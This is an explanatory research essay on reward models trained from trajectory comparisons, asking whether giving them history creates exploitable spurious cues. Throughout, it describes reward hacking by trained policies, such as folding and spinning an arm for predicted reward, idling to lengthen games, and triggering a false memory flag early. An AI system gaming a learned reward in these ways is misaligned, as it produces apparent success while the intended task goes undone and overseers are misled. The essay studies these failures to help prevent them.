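# Does Giving a Reward Model Access to History Create More Spurious Cues to Exploit?

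## Reward models, trajectory comparisons and the forms history can take

In reinforcement learning, a program called a policy chooses actions in an environment, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy so that it collects more of a numerical reward. This reward is easy to define for chess, but nobody knows how to write a formula for cleaning a table well or answering a question tactfully. For tasks like these, the reward usually comes from a reward model, a function that learns to score behaviour from people's judgements of examples.

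The designer of a reward model can have it score each step from the current situation alone, or can also give it history, such as a step count, a record of events or a whole transcript. One argument against including history is that it gives the model more accidental patterns to fit and the policy more ways to collect unearned reward. But others argue that a model without history cannot be correct where people's preferences depend on the past.

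### Learning a reward from comparisons

The standard method for training a reward model on trajectory comparisons comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which trained policies for Atari games and simulated robots. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions an agent passes through, and a segment is the part of it that a person sees. Contractors watched pairs of segments as video clips one to two seconds long, and took three to five seconds on the average pair. They could prefer one clip, call the two equal, or decline to compare them, and never had to give a score. Pairs they declined to compare were left out of the data.

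The reward model, written r̂, assigns a number to every step. Adding up the numbers over a segment gives its predicted return. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, then turns two returns into the probability that a person prefers segment 1 to segment 2:

$$\hat{P}[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat{r}(s^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat{r}(s^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat{r}(s^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

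Suppose the model scores the three steps of one segment 1, 0 and 2, and the three steps of another 1, 1 and 0. The returns are 3 and 2, and the probability that a person prefers the higher-scoring segment is e³/(e³ + e²), or about 0.73. This probability depends only on the difference between the returns, so it would be the same for returns of 103 and 102.

Training adjusts r̂ to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the person chose the segment with return 3 and 1.31 if they chose the other one. Training raises the scores of steps in the chosen segment and lowers those in the rejected one, and the changes are larger when the model gave the choice a low probability. But each label covers a whole segment and doesn't indicate which step, or which feature of a step, led to the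 preference, so the model has to divide the credit using whatever regularities it finds in the data.

The policy then trains by ordinary reinforcement learning, using the predicted reward in place of a real one. In the 2017 system, policy training and labelling ran at the same time. People compared segments of the policy's latest behaviour, and their comparisons were used to update the reward model. Christiano and colleagues reported that this continuing feedback kept the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward.

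Recent papers still use this recipe. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026) follows it to fit groups of three reward models to 100,000 comparisons drawn from 500 saved trajectories. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) both collect people's reasons along with their choices, but still add up per-step scores and pass the totals through Bradley–Terry. For language models, the unit is usually a whole response. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that reads a prompt and a response and returns one number. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) calls the summed formula the partial-return model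 and presents a regret model as an alternative, in which people judge how far a segment falls short of the best available behaviour.

### Memoryless and history-based rewards

In the formula above, each step's score depends only on the current state s and action a. This reward model, r(s, a), is memoryless, or Markovian. The same action in the same state earns the same score at step 3 and at step 300, whatever happened in between. A history-based reward model, r(s, a, h), also takes a hidden state h, a summary of the past that the model updates at every step.

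The clearest formal statement comes from Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*. They write the return G of a trajectory ξ as

$$G(\xi) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} R(s_t, a_t, h_{t+1}), \qquad h_{t+1} = \delta(h_t, s_t, a_t)$$

Here δ is the update rule, and h starts from a fixed value h₀. At each step, the rule updates h using the current state and action, then the reward function R scores the step, and then the environment moves on. Past states and actions influence h, but their definition allows no causal path from h back to later states, so the hidden state, in their word, "spectates". The mathematics is the same whether h represents a fact about the world that the person sees but the state description omits, or something in the person's head, such as a mood or a bias towards recent moments.

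Early and colleagues trained their models on total returns, whereas most of the field uses comparisons. The same h can be used in a Bradley–Terry model by summing r̂(s, a, h) instead of r̂(s, a). They also gave the policy the memory h along with the state, because the state alone does not determine which actions will earn reward. The policy can therefore act on h, even though the environment's transitions do not depend on it.

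The distinction between the two kinds of model is also less sharp than the notation suggests. If a step counter is added to the state, a model that needed h only to track time becomes memoryless by definition but computes the same scores. For Atari, Christiano and colleagues gave their reward model the preceding four observations, which are already a short history. How much of the past can affect the score matters more than whether it enters through the state or through h.

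### From a step counter to a whole transcript

The narrowest form of history is the step index. In Early and colleagues' Timer task, the agent moves around a square for 100 steps. Each step it spends in a treasure zone within the square gives a reward of -1 up to step 50 and +1 afterwards. The state contains only the agent's position. The hidden state is the step number, which increases by one at each step.

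An event flag or counter records something the agent did. The Key task uses the same square, and h changes from 0 to 1 and stays there once the agent enters a second zone, which holds a key. The treasure gives a reward only when h is 1. The same researchers modified Lunar Lander, a standard simulated spacecraft task, so that h counts the steps spent on the landing pad up to 50, after which the reward favours taking off and hovering. *RLAF* (2025) uses a finite automaton, a more general device with a fixed list of states and fixed rules for moving between them. The automaton also generates the preferences over segments, with no human involved.

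The designer chooses what a flag or counter records, but a recurrent network learns what to keep. Early and colleagues used a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which carries a vector of numbers from step to step, and limited the vector to two numbers so that they could plot it. A footnote in the 2017 paper had already proposed a recurrent reward model for environments where the agent sees only part of the state. For such environments, *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) instead summarizes past observations and actions as a belief, meaning a probability distribution over the unseen state.

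A recurrent network has to compress the past into its vector, but attention can access earlier steps directly. *Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) uses attention to compute a score at each step t from every state and action in the segment up to t. It also weights each step's score, and the weights depend on the entire segment, including later steps. If every weight is 1 and every score depends only on the present state and action, the formula reduces to the memoryless one. The history-based model can therefore express every function that a memoryless model can, as well as functions that depend on history.

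The widest form of history is the full transcript. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, built a test for reward models and language-model judges that score agents working with software tools. The evaluator receives the list of tools, the conversation, and the agent's complete run, including every tool call and its output. Runs are paired, and the evaluator has to favour the better one in each pair. They last between 2 and 64 turns, with a mean of 10.6. The evaluator judges each run as a whole, but a per-step reward can use just as much history. *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines such a reward as r_t(O₁:ₜ, A₁:ₜ), which can be any function of all the observations and actions so far. Timer's step count and Key's flag are very simple special cases of this function.

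### Spurious cues and exploitable cues

The true return of a trajectory is its total value by the standard the designer intends. A spurious cue is an input pattern that predicts the labels in the training data but does not determine the true return. Response length is the usual example in language models, and Yang and colleagues count it among the factors that do not causally influence the true reward.

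*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) observes that researchers still lack a unified formal definition of shortcut learning. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) offers a strict one, which splits the input into a core part and a spurious part and requires the spurious part to carry information about the target that the core part lacks during training, but none in deployment. This is too strict for reward models. If the labels follow the true return exactly, the core features determine every label, so no other feature can add information and none counts as spurious. Yet a reward model can still rely on the wrong feature. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) gave a memoryless reward model all the information it needed to infer the true reward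 for a robot that feeds a patient. In most of the training runs, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The learned reward relied on the signed gap between spoon and mouth instead of the distance, and the robot trained on it moved the spoon towards the head and even behind it.

That robot had found an exploitable cue, which is a spurious cue that a policy can produce at will and that raises predicted reward without raising true return. Policies cannot control some spurious cues, such as the lighting in the training clips. True return does not have to fall when a policy exploits a cue. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses a rising proxy score with falling task performance as its working signal of overoptimization, but it also allows for exploits that raise the score without changing the quality of the work.

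Tien and colleagues remark that a variable may be causal in one context and not in another, and elapsed time is an example. In Timer, the reward for standing in the treasure zone depends on the time. An agent that stands there from step 21 to step 40 earns −20, and one that stands there from step 61 to step 80 earns +20. Key has the same square and treasure zone, but its reward does not depend on time. However, an agent in Key can gain the key and never lose it, so the share of agents holding it can only grow during an episode, and late visits to the treasure will tend to earn reward more often than early ones. A reward model with a step counter could therefore fit "late and in the treasure zone" in place of "has the key". A policy could then skip the key, wait in the treasure zone, and collect predicted reward without earning any true reward. Early and colleagues found a similar error in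 their own recurrent model, whose memory drifted towards "has the key" while the agent merely stood in the treasure zone.

There is no general list of safe and unsafe inputs, because whether an input such as a step counter belongs in a reward model depends on the task. A designer who knew exactly how the reward depends on time would have much less need to learn the reward from comparisons.

### Three claims inside one question

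The question of whether giving a reward model access to history creates more spurious cues to exploit combines three separate claims, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for the others.

The claim about what a model can fit is about which functions are available to it, so it can be proved mathematically, without an experiment. If the state contains no clock, no function r(s, a) can express "late steps are worth more", but a function r(s, a, h) can.

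Whether a model fits such cues depends on the data, the network and the training procedure. *UNMASK* (2026), a study of text classifiers, distinguishes the attributes that correlate spuriously with a dataset's labels from those a trained model relies on, which may be only a subset. Simplicity seems to affect which cues a model learns. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses a small neural network whose correct rule is exclusive-or, true when exactly one of two inputs is true, and whose training data also contain a simpler linear correlate. When the correlation is as strong as it can be, the correlate inevitably dominates what the network learns. This theorem is about a classifier, so applying it to reward models is a guess. It might apply because a step counter is a very simple feature, often simpler than the reasons people prefer one trajectory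 to another.

Whether a spurious cue is exploited depends on what the policy does during training. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) restates a well-known criterion: a learned reward is hackable if it ranks one policy strictly above another that is actually strictly better. The paper points out that the existence of such a pair does not determine how good or bad the trained policy will be. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove, in a simplified setting with a single prompt and exact gradients, that reward errors on outputs the starting policy almost never produces have a negligible effect on training. Some errors even speed up the gain in true reward, because a low score on a mediocre output keeps the policy from settling there. A reward model may therefore learn a spurious history cue that does no damage, provided the policy starts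 far enough from the behaviour that triggers it.

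## Why added history lets more reward functions fit the same labels

A history-based reward function can ignore its history, so the set H of history-based reward functions contains the set M of memoryless ones. A reward function fits a fixed set of comparisons D if its cross-entropy loss on D is below some threshold. A function that ignores history has the same loss whether it is treated as a member of M or of H, so the set H_D of history-based functions that fit D contains the set M_D of memoryless functions that fit D. Adding history therefore cannot shrink the set of functions that fit D, and may enlarge it.

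Let V(r) be the true return of the policy that results from training on r. As long as at least one memoryless function fits the labels,

$$\min_{r \in H_D} V(r) \;\le\; \min_{r \in M_D} V(r) \;\le\; \max_{r \in M_D} V(r) \;\le\; \max_{r \in H_D} V(r)$$

because a search over a larger set can only find a lower minimum and a higher maximum, or the same ones. The inequality on the left is the argument against history: the worst reward function that fits the labels can only get worse. The one on the right is the argument for it.

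In the Key task, adding a recurrent memory lets a model express both the true reward, which requires the key, and the spurious rule "late and in the treasure zone". Both can fit the same labels. The inequalities hold whichever one training finds, so we can't use them to predict which it will be.

The argument also depends on keeping the threshold fixed. If only the functions with the lowest loss count as fitting, adding history can shrink the set of functions that fit. Suppose the Key data include many agents that reached the treasure late without the key. A model that tracks the key will predict those labels better than any memoryless model can, so the memoryless functions that had tied for the lowest loss no longer fit.

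### Counting the possible histories

How much the set of reward functions that fit the labels grows depends on how freely the reward may vary with history. Suppose an agent observes three binary facts at each step, such as whether a door is open, whether a light is on and whether it is holding an object. Leaving actions aside, one step has 2³ = 8 possible inputs, so a memoryless reward is a table of eight numbers. By step 10 the agent has observed 30 binary facts, so there are 2³⁰ (about 1.07 billion) possible histories. A reward with a separate value for each history needs that many numbers for step 10 alone.

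One comparison constrains a table of that size very little. The predicted return of a segment is a sum of table entries, so the difference between two returns is a weighted sum of entries, and the table affects the label only through that difference. Each comparison therefore constrains one direction in the space of possible tables. A thousand comparisons constrain at most a thousand directions and leave more than 1.07 billion free. A label also shows only which return was larger, not by how much.

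If the segments have equal length, the same thousand comparisons could determine all the differences between the memoryless table's eight entries, leaving only a constant added to every entry unknown.

Collecting more labels helps less than their number suggests. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) points out that N segments form N(N−1)/2 pairs, too many to label, so designers set a budget of comparisons. But even labeling every pair would constrain at most N−1 directions, because the differences in return between the first segment and each of the others determine all the remaining differences. Tien and colleagues trained reward models on as many as 52,326 comparisons, which is exactly the number of pairs that 324 trajectories can form. If they compared every pair of 324 trajectories, the labels constrained at most 323 directions.

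With unlimited comparisons, the ambiguity would nearly disappear. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that the full distribution of comparisons between trajectory fragments determines the reward of every possible transition. The theorem requires very flexible comparisons, including ones between a single transition and an empty trajectory. It should extend to history-based rewards, because a designer can treat the entire history as the state, but the comparisons would then have to cover all billion histories.

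Some of the extra freedom is harmless because it only changes when the agent receives reward. A history-based reward function can give a reward at step 3 or delay it until step 10 without changing the total for a complete episode. If episodes in the example last ten steps, the reward table for all ten steps has about 1.23 billion entries. About 153 million of the independent ways to change those entries only move reward between steps, while the other 1.07 billion change the total reward of at least one complete episode.

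### Why the count is an upper limit

The count treats each history's score as a separate choice, but a neural network computes all its scores from one shared set of weights, so changing the score of one history also changes the scores of similar histories. Training also tends to reach functions that fit the labels using a few strong regularities before ones that fit them by memorising individual histories.

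In the navigation tasks that Early and colleagues used to test recurrent reward models, the agent chooses one of five actions at each of 100 steps. This allows 5¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁶⁹, different action sequences, far more than the 5,000 trajectories in each task's dataset. The best type of model still predicted the intended rewards accurately on test trajectories. In the Timer task, the model had arranged the steps of the episode along a curve in the space of its two memory numbers, with wider spacing around step 50, where the reward changes sign. The set-up made the problem easier than usual, because the labels were total returns, which are more informative than comparisons, and the researchers knew in advance that two memory numbers would be enough.

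However, a simple rule can still be the wrong one. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained a reward model for a grid world where a goal block appears in one of two corners. The model received pictures from before and after each move. The true reward is 1 if the agent now covers a block that was visible in the earlier picture, and 0 otherwise. The network instead learned to output about 1 when the later picture showed no goal block, and about 0 when it showed one. This matches the true reward in training because the agent hides the only block when it reaches it. But when the researchers removed the block altogether, the output was still close to 1.

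The earlier picture in this experiment is a one-step history. The network made little use of it, even though the true rule requires it and the researchers trained the network directly on the true reward rather than on comparisons. So a model given more of the past may not use it, and the false rule it learns may need no history. A larger choice of functions also doesn't reliably produce a better one. Larger networks can represent more functions, but Tien and colleagues found that increasing the size of their reward models did not necessarily improve the resulting policies.

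### Cues that a memoryless model can already use

A memoryless model can access several cues about the past, although the argument against history assumes it can't.

A reward model can use segment length as a cue without any memory. If it adds a constant c to the reward of every step, it adds c times the number of steps to the return. With c = 0.1, a segment of 50 steps gains 5 and a segment of 30 steps gains 3. If the two are otherwise equal, the model gives the longer one a 0.88 probability of being preferred. So if people's choices correlate with length, a memoryless model can fit that correlation by adjusting c alone.

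The standard set-up, as *SP3O* (2026) describes it, avoids this by comparing segments of the same length. The constant then cancels, but the labels no longer contain any information about it, which matters when episodes can end early. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give the example of an agent that loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. Adding 2 to every step's reward turns the loss into a gain of 1. Comparisons between segments of equal length come out the same, but the best policy now avoids the goal. They suggest this problem may partly explain why researchers so often force all episodes to have the same length.

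A memoryless model can learn to reward length even when each pair of clips is equally long. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced T-REX, which learns a reward from ranked demonstrations. Its reward model for Atari games received four consecutive frames at a time, with the score and number of lives masked. On Pong, the model learned to reward longer games that ended without a significant win or loss. The resulting policy still averaged −2.0, compared with −6 for the best demonstration.

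The state can also give a memoryless model information about the past, as a clock, a fuel gauge or a running score does. Early and colleagues built two toy problems to illustrate this. In the first, each step shows the position of a toggle switch and a number, and the reward is the number if the switch is on and 0 if it is off. In the second, each step shows only whether someone pressed a button, and each press flips a hidden switch that determines the reward. Their memoryless network solved the first problem but failed on the second. Both rewards depend on a switch's position, and the only difference is whether the state shows it.

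Michaud and colleagues found that a reward model for Seaquest, an Atari submarine game, relied mainly on the part of the screen that shows the score. The score changes at the same moment as the agent receives its reward, so the model could detect a reward from the change in pixels without interpreting the digits. In Breakout, the score updates one step after the reward, and the model relied on the position of the ball instead.

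Physical effects that fade with time work in the same way. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) presents grid-world tasks in which the agent carries a glass of water. The water ripples while the agent moves and settles when the agent stops. In runs where the agent walks straight to the goal and stops, calm water predicts success, although the agent could calm the water by stopping anywhere. The ripples are a short record of recent movement, and a memoryless reward model can simply reward calm water.

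On the simplest of these tasks, standard preference learning produced an average true return of 12.9, with a standard deviation of 8.2 over five runs. Chen and colleagues attribute differences like this to how often the reward model learned the spurious goal. Their method, which selects the runs to compare and sorts them into a complete ranking, raised the average to 18.1, with a standard deviation of 2.2. The model had the same inputs in both cases, so the choice of comparisons also affects which fitting function it learns. With only five runs per method, the statistical evidence for the improvement is modest.

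### Cues that need memory

A memoryless model cannot use the order of steps, because its return is a sum, which is the same in any order. Suppose an agent in the Key task walks around a closed loop that passes through the key zone and the treasure zone. One episode starts just before the key zone, another starts just before the treasure zone, and each lasts exactly one lap. The agent has the key when it reaches the treasure only in the first episode. But because the two episodes contain the same positions and actions, every memoryless reward gives them equal returns and predicts a preference probability of 0.5, however much data the designer collects.

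A reward model that sees only the current state also cannot use past events unless they leave a trace in that state, such as an empty hook where the key used to hang. If the state has no clock, the model cannot use the combination of time and position either, which determines the true reward in Timer but not in Key.

### When comparisons can teach a reward for elapsed time

The simplest cue that a step counter adds is a pure time term, f(t), which depends on the step number and on nothing else. Suppose the model's reward is g(s, a) + f(t), and a person compares two clips of L steps, one starting at step i and the other at step j. The time term contributes

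$$\sum_{t=i}^{i+L-1} f(t) \;-\; \sum_{t=j}^{j+L-1} f(t)$$

to the difference between their returns. If both clips start at the same step, the two sums are equal and cancel. The labels then provide no evidence for or against any choice of f.

If the clips come from different points of an episode, the sums of the time term generally differ. Suppose f(t) = 0.01t and two clips of ten steps start at steps 11 and 31. The time term adds 1.55 to the first return and 3.55 to the second. Even if the agent behaves identically in both clips, the model gives the later one a 0.88 probability of being preferred. The time term also doesn't cancel when two segments start together and one runs longer, because nothing offsets its value over the extra steps.

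A reward model can learn a time term when clips start at different steps, but training will favour that term only if the labels tend to prefer later clips, or earlier ones. The sampling rule that Brown and colleagues used for most of their Atari games produces labels that favour later clips. They first cut a clip from the worse of two demonstrations, then an equally long clip from the better one, starting at the same step or later. They found that this worked better than cutting clips at random, probably in part because it encourages rewards that increase as the game progresses. But the preferred clip never starts earlier than the other, so a reward of f(t) = 0.01t, which ignores the screen, would get every label right apart from ties where both clips start at the same step.

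The T-REX model had no step counter, so it could not learn this function directly, although the screen may show how far a game has progressed. *TROFI* (2025) still trains a memoryless reward on pairs of partial trajectories, as T-REX did. If a designer added a step counter to a model but kept the original sampling rule, counting steps would be one of the easiest ways to fit the labels.

When people supply the labels, the pattern depends on how they judge a clip. *SP3O* notes that a person may prefer one of two clips with equal returns because it ends in a better state. If the agent gets steadily closer to success during an episode, later clips tend to end in better states, and a time term can fit the resulting preference. The regret model of Knox and colleagues has a different implication. For an environment without randomness, it defines the regret of a clip as

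$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big)$$

where V* is the best return available from a state. A late clip gets no credit for having started close to the goal, because the formula compares its end with its own beginning. Knox and colleagues found that regret predicted people's choices better than summed reward did in a grid-world delivery task. People who judge clips by regret should give a time term less to fit.

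Cutting both clips from the same steps of their episodes removes the evidence for a reward term that depends only on time. In episodes of fixed length, such a term adds the same amount to every return anyway, so a policy gains nothing from it. But matching the steps does not remove cues that combine time with the state. Suppose two agents in Key each complete a 100-step episode and spend 20 steps in the treasure zone, one from step 21 to step 40 without the key and the other from step 61 to step 80 with it. The second agent's episode is labelled as better, and "late and in the treasure zone" predicts this as well as "has the key" does.

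## When a policy can exploit a history cue

A spurious cue in a reward model does harm only once a policy changes its behaviour to produce it. The policy has to be able to produce the cue, and the resulting increase in predicted reward has to outweigh any drawbacks of doing so. The cue also has to stop predicting true return once the policy pursues it, and the policy needs enough information to find the behaviour and repeat it. Many cues that a model has fitted don't meet all of these conditions.

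Michaud and colleagues trained a grid-world reward network that outputs about 1 whenever it sees no goal block. The agent can make a goal block disappear only by standing on it, so it can earn the false reward only by doing the task. The researchers then moved the network to a grid world with two goal blocks, where covering one leaves the other visible. The network's output was now near 0 when the agent reached a goal and slightly negative elsewhere, yet policies trained on it still earned almost the same true return as policies trained on the true reward. But the researchers note that if the world contained an object that removed every goal block, an agent trained on this reward would go to that object, and the reward would fail catastrophically.

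Some history cues are harmless for the same reason. In the Key task, the memory that Early and colleagues trained recorded both whether the agent had the key and which of two areas it started in. Even if the reward depended on the starting area, a policy couldn't exploit that, because the environment sets the area before the policy acts.

Whether a policy benefits from exploiting a false cue depends on how much predicted return the intended behaviour gets. Suppose an agent in Key can fetch the key, reach the treasure zone at step 26 and stay there until step 100, for a true return of 75. If the reward model gives 1 for each step in the treasure zone after step 50, this agent has a predicted return of 50, and so does an agent that never fetches the key. Training will probably produce a policy that skips the key, because random exploration finds the treasure zone alone more easily than both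 zones in the right order. Now suppose the model has learned a mixture that gives 0.7 per step for treasure with the key and 0.3 per step for treasure after step 50. The predicted return is then 67.5 with the key and 15 without it. The reward still includes the false cue, but the policy has a strong incentive to fetch the key.

A cue can stop tracking true return even when the reward model is accurate on test comparisons. In Reacher, a simulated task where a robot arm moves its tip to a target, the memoryless reward that Tien and colleagues trained predicted 96.6% of test comparisons correctly. It also correctly ranked a folded arm below a successful reach. But the policy trained on it folded the arm and spun it very fast. This policy's predicted return was 45.0, compared with 3.4 for a policy trained on the true reward, but its true return was −42.7, compared with −5.6. Optimisation had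 moved the policy away from the behaviour in the training data. A step counter could mislead in the same way, because elapsed time may predict success among agents attempting a task but stops doing so once a policy learns to wait.

### Time bonuses and the end of an episode

Suppose the reward model has learned g(s, a) + f(t), where f is a pure time term, and the episode ends at step τ. The predicted return of a policy π is

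$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\tau} g(s_t, a_t)\right] + \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[F(\tau)\right], \qquad F(n) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} f(t)$$

If every episode lasts T steps, the second part is F(T) for every policy, so the time term shifts all predicted returns equally and doesn't change their ranking, whatever shape f has. This is also true with discounting, because the discounted sum of f is the same for every policy. But it only applies to a term that depends on time alone. A policy can raise its reward for being "late and in the treasure zone" even when the episode length is fixed, because it controls where the agent stands.

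If the policy can end the episode, it also controls F(τ). For example, the time term f(t) = 0.01t would fit almost every label produced by T-REX's sampling rule. It adds up to 12.75 over 50 steps and 50.5 over 100, so an agent that finishes at step 50 loses 37.75. Unless finishing early adds at least that much reward, the policy does better by continuing, and if it can finish on the last step, it can collect both the time reward and the reward for finishing. If f is negative, the policy gains by ending the episode early, even if the quickest way to do so is to fail.

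A memoryless model can make a simple version of this error by adding a constant to the reward at every step. With a step counter, f can also change sign during the episode. If f is positive up to step 60 and negative afterwards, the policy earns the largest time bonus by ending the episode at step 60, whether or not it has finished the task.

Knox and colleagues found the constant version in human-labelled data. In their first 1,437 comparisons, the two clips in a pair always contained the same number of moves before any ending, so the penalty for a move cancelled out of the summed-reward model's predictions. The resulting policy scored −12.7 on a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and optimal behaviour 1. The regret model's policy, learned from the same data, scored 0.999.

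The researchers then added pairs in which one clip ended earlier than the other, and fixed the reward after the ending at zero. With this reference point, the labels can determine whether an extra step is good or bad. When they split the data into five or ten parts, the summed-reward model produced near-optimal policies in every part with these pairs included. Removing the pairs brought the score back to −12.7. The method assumes that people value the time after an ending at zero. Knox and colleagues doubt that this is always true because, for example, finishing one task may free the agent to do another.

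Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, directly tested whether a learned reward gave policies an incentive to prolong the game. They learned a distribution over memoryless reward functions from 12 ranked demonstrations of Atari games. In Beam Rider, a shooting game, better policies also played for longer, so they suspected that the learned reward included a small positive reward for every step. To check, they wrote a policy that does nothing, which kept the game running for 99,994 steps until the emulator timed out. Its game score was 0, but its average predicted return was 102.5, compared with 57.6 for the best of four partly trained policies, which had a game score of 2,586.7 in games lasting 2,965 steps on average. The idle policy's predicted return per step was only about a nineteenth as high, so its advantage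 came entirely from the length of its game.

However, the researchers wrote the idle policy by hand, and their training did not produce it. The policies they trained on the learned rewards averaged more than 5,500 points in Beam Rider, compared with 1,332 for the best demonstration. In Breakout, an idle policy that never released the ball had a predicted return of 41.2, higher than any of the partly trained policies. A policy trained on the learned reward played well and had a predicted return of 98.2. When Brown and colleagues added one game from each of these two policies to the ranking, the idle policy's predicted return fell to −5.0 and the trained policy's rose to 606.8, which removed the incentive to stall, at least in Breakout.

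Imitation learning offers a clearer case of training that went wrong. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) learns a reward from how well a classifier can distinguish the agent's behaviour from an expert's, and the formula the designer chooses can make that reward always positive or always negative. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) reports that with positive rewards, agents learned none of the tasks and their episodes always ran to the time limit. Negative rewards worked well when completing the task was the only way to end an episode, but when there were other ways, they led to shorter episodes and fewer successes.

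This bias can also make a method look better than it is. *DERAIL* (2020) includes a pair of tasks in which the agent can move between two states until time runs out or enter a third state that ends the episode. The reward for each step is +1 in one task and −1 in the other. A method that always ends the episode early does well on the second task without learning anything about its reward, but its poor performance on the first task reveals the bias.

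None of these learned rewards had a step counter, so they show the effect of episode length but don't test history itself. The four navigation tasks used by Early and colleagues wouldn't reveal a pure time bonus either, because every episode lasts 100 steps.

Christiano and colleagues removed variable-length episodes from their experiments for a different reason. They found that the rule for ending an episode, such as stopping when a robot falls over, gives the agent information about the task even if it never sees the reward. In the robot tasks they replaced these endings with penalties that the agent had to learn, and in Atari they hid the ends of episodes from the agent. Fixing the length also removes the agent's incentive to prolong an episode or end it early.

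Designers of language models usually can't fix the length this way. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) explains that a response ends when the model emits an end-of-sequence token, so the policy determines its length. The paper also describes DAPO, a method that penalises responses beyond a length threshold and increases the penalty the further they exceed it. This penalty is a negative time term that the designer adds on purpose.

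### One act that pays until the end

A remembered event can create an incentive even when all episodes have the same length. Suppose a history-based model has learned a spurious flag that switches on when the agent touches a certain wall and adds 0.1 to the reward on every later step. An agent that touches the wall at step 5 of 100 gets the bonus on the remaining 95 steps, a total of 9.5. In general, a flag that switches on at step k of a T-step episode and adds w per later step adds w(T − k) in total, so the policy gains most by triggering it early.

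A memoryless model that wrongly rewards contact with the wall gives that reward only while the agent is touching the wall. To collect 9.5, the agent would have to stay there for 95 steps and give up most of the task. With the flag, the agent can touch the wall once and then carry on with the task. The flag doesn't affect the environment, so it doesn't hinder the agent later. Some memoryless rewards also let a policy collect repeatedly, by looping.

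This makes the flag easy to exploit, but it also limits the damage. If the treasure gives a reward of 1 per step, a detour to the wall that delays the agent by nine steps loses 9 and gains 9.5, so it raises the total reward, while a ten-step detour would lower it. The policy therefore loses at most nine steps of treasure, out of perhaps 75. In an episode of 1,000 steps, the same flag adds 99.5, so a detour of up to 99 steps would raise the total reward.

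A false event does much more damage if it replaces a condition of the task. If touching the wall changes the memory to "has the key", the model will reward every later step in the treasure zone, and the policy can collect that reward without fetching the real key. The drift towards "has the key" in Early and colleagues' recurrent model is an error of this kind.

Short clips can make a false flag look less important than it is. If the flag is on throughout one ten-step clip and off throughout another, it changes the difference in their returns by 1 and the predicted preference from 0.5 to 0.73. The same flag can add 9.5 to the return of a full episode, but a designer who sees only its effect on clips might dismiss the error.

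### Rewards that stop registering mistakes

A time cue can also do harm when a policy cannot exploit it. If elapsed time already predicts the labels, training teaches the reward model less about what the agent should do.

This follows from the Bradley–Terry loss. For each comparison, the size of the loss's gradient with respect to the difference in returns is proportional to 1 − P̂, where P̂ is the probability the model gave to the person's choice. An untrained model that gives both clips the same return has P̂ = 0.5, so the gradient is 0.5. In the earlier example of two ten-step clips, the time term alone gave the later clip a probability of 0.88. If the person preferred that clip, the gradient falls to 0.12, about a quarter of its size in the untrained model. If the time term becomes ten times steeper, the gradient is practically zero, and the model learns almost nothing from the comparison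 about the states in the two clips.

If a robot drops a cup halfway through a task of fixed length, a model that relies on time will keep raising its score after the drop. The robot can't exploit this cue because it can't make time pass faster, but dropping the cup hardly changes its predicted return. A progress reward model, which scores how far a task has advanced, could fail in the same way.

A policy can get worse when the reward model substitutes time for some parts of the state reward more than others. If the model instead divided every state reward by four, the best policy would stay the same. Suppose dropping the cup has a true penalty of 1, and moving slowly enough to prevent the drop has a penalty of 0.2. If the model learns a penalty of only 0.1 for the drop but the full 0.2 for moving slowly, the best policy under the learned reward is to move fast and drop the cup.

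These two failures need different checks. When a policy exploits a reward, its predicted return can be far above that of a policy known to be good, as in Reacher. An uninformative reward gives good and bad behaviour similar returns, so looking for suspiciously high scores would miss it. To detect it, a designer could compare clips from the same steps of an episode, with and without a mistake. The time term cancels, so any remaining difference must come from the state. Training on pairs where the earlier clip is preferred also helps, because a model that relies on time predicts those labels badly and is strongly pushed to learn something else.

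### Whether the policy sees the memory

Early and colleagues gave the policy the reward model's memory as well as the state. For comparison, they trained agents on the true reward without the true hidden state, and these performed poorly. In Timer, for example, an agent's position doesn't indicate when the reward turns positive.

The learned memory can be more useful to a policy than the true hidden state. In Timer and Lunar Lander, agents trained with Early and colleagues' best recurrent model outperformed agents given both the true reward and the true hidden state. The researchers suggest the learned memory was easier for the policy to use.

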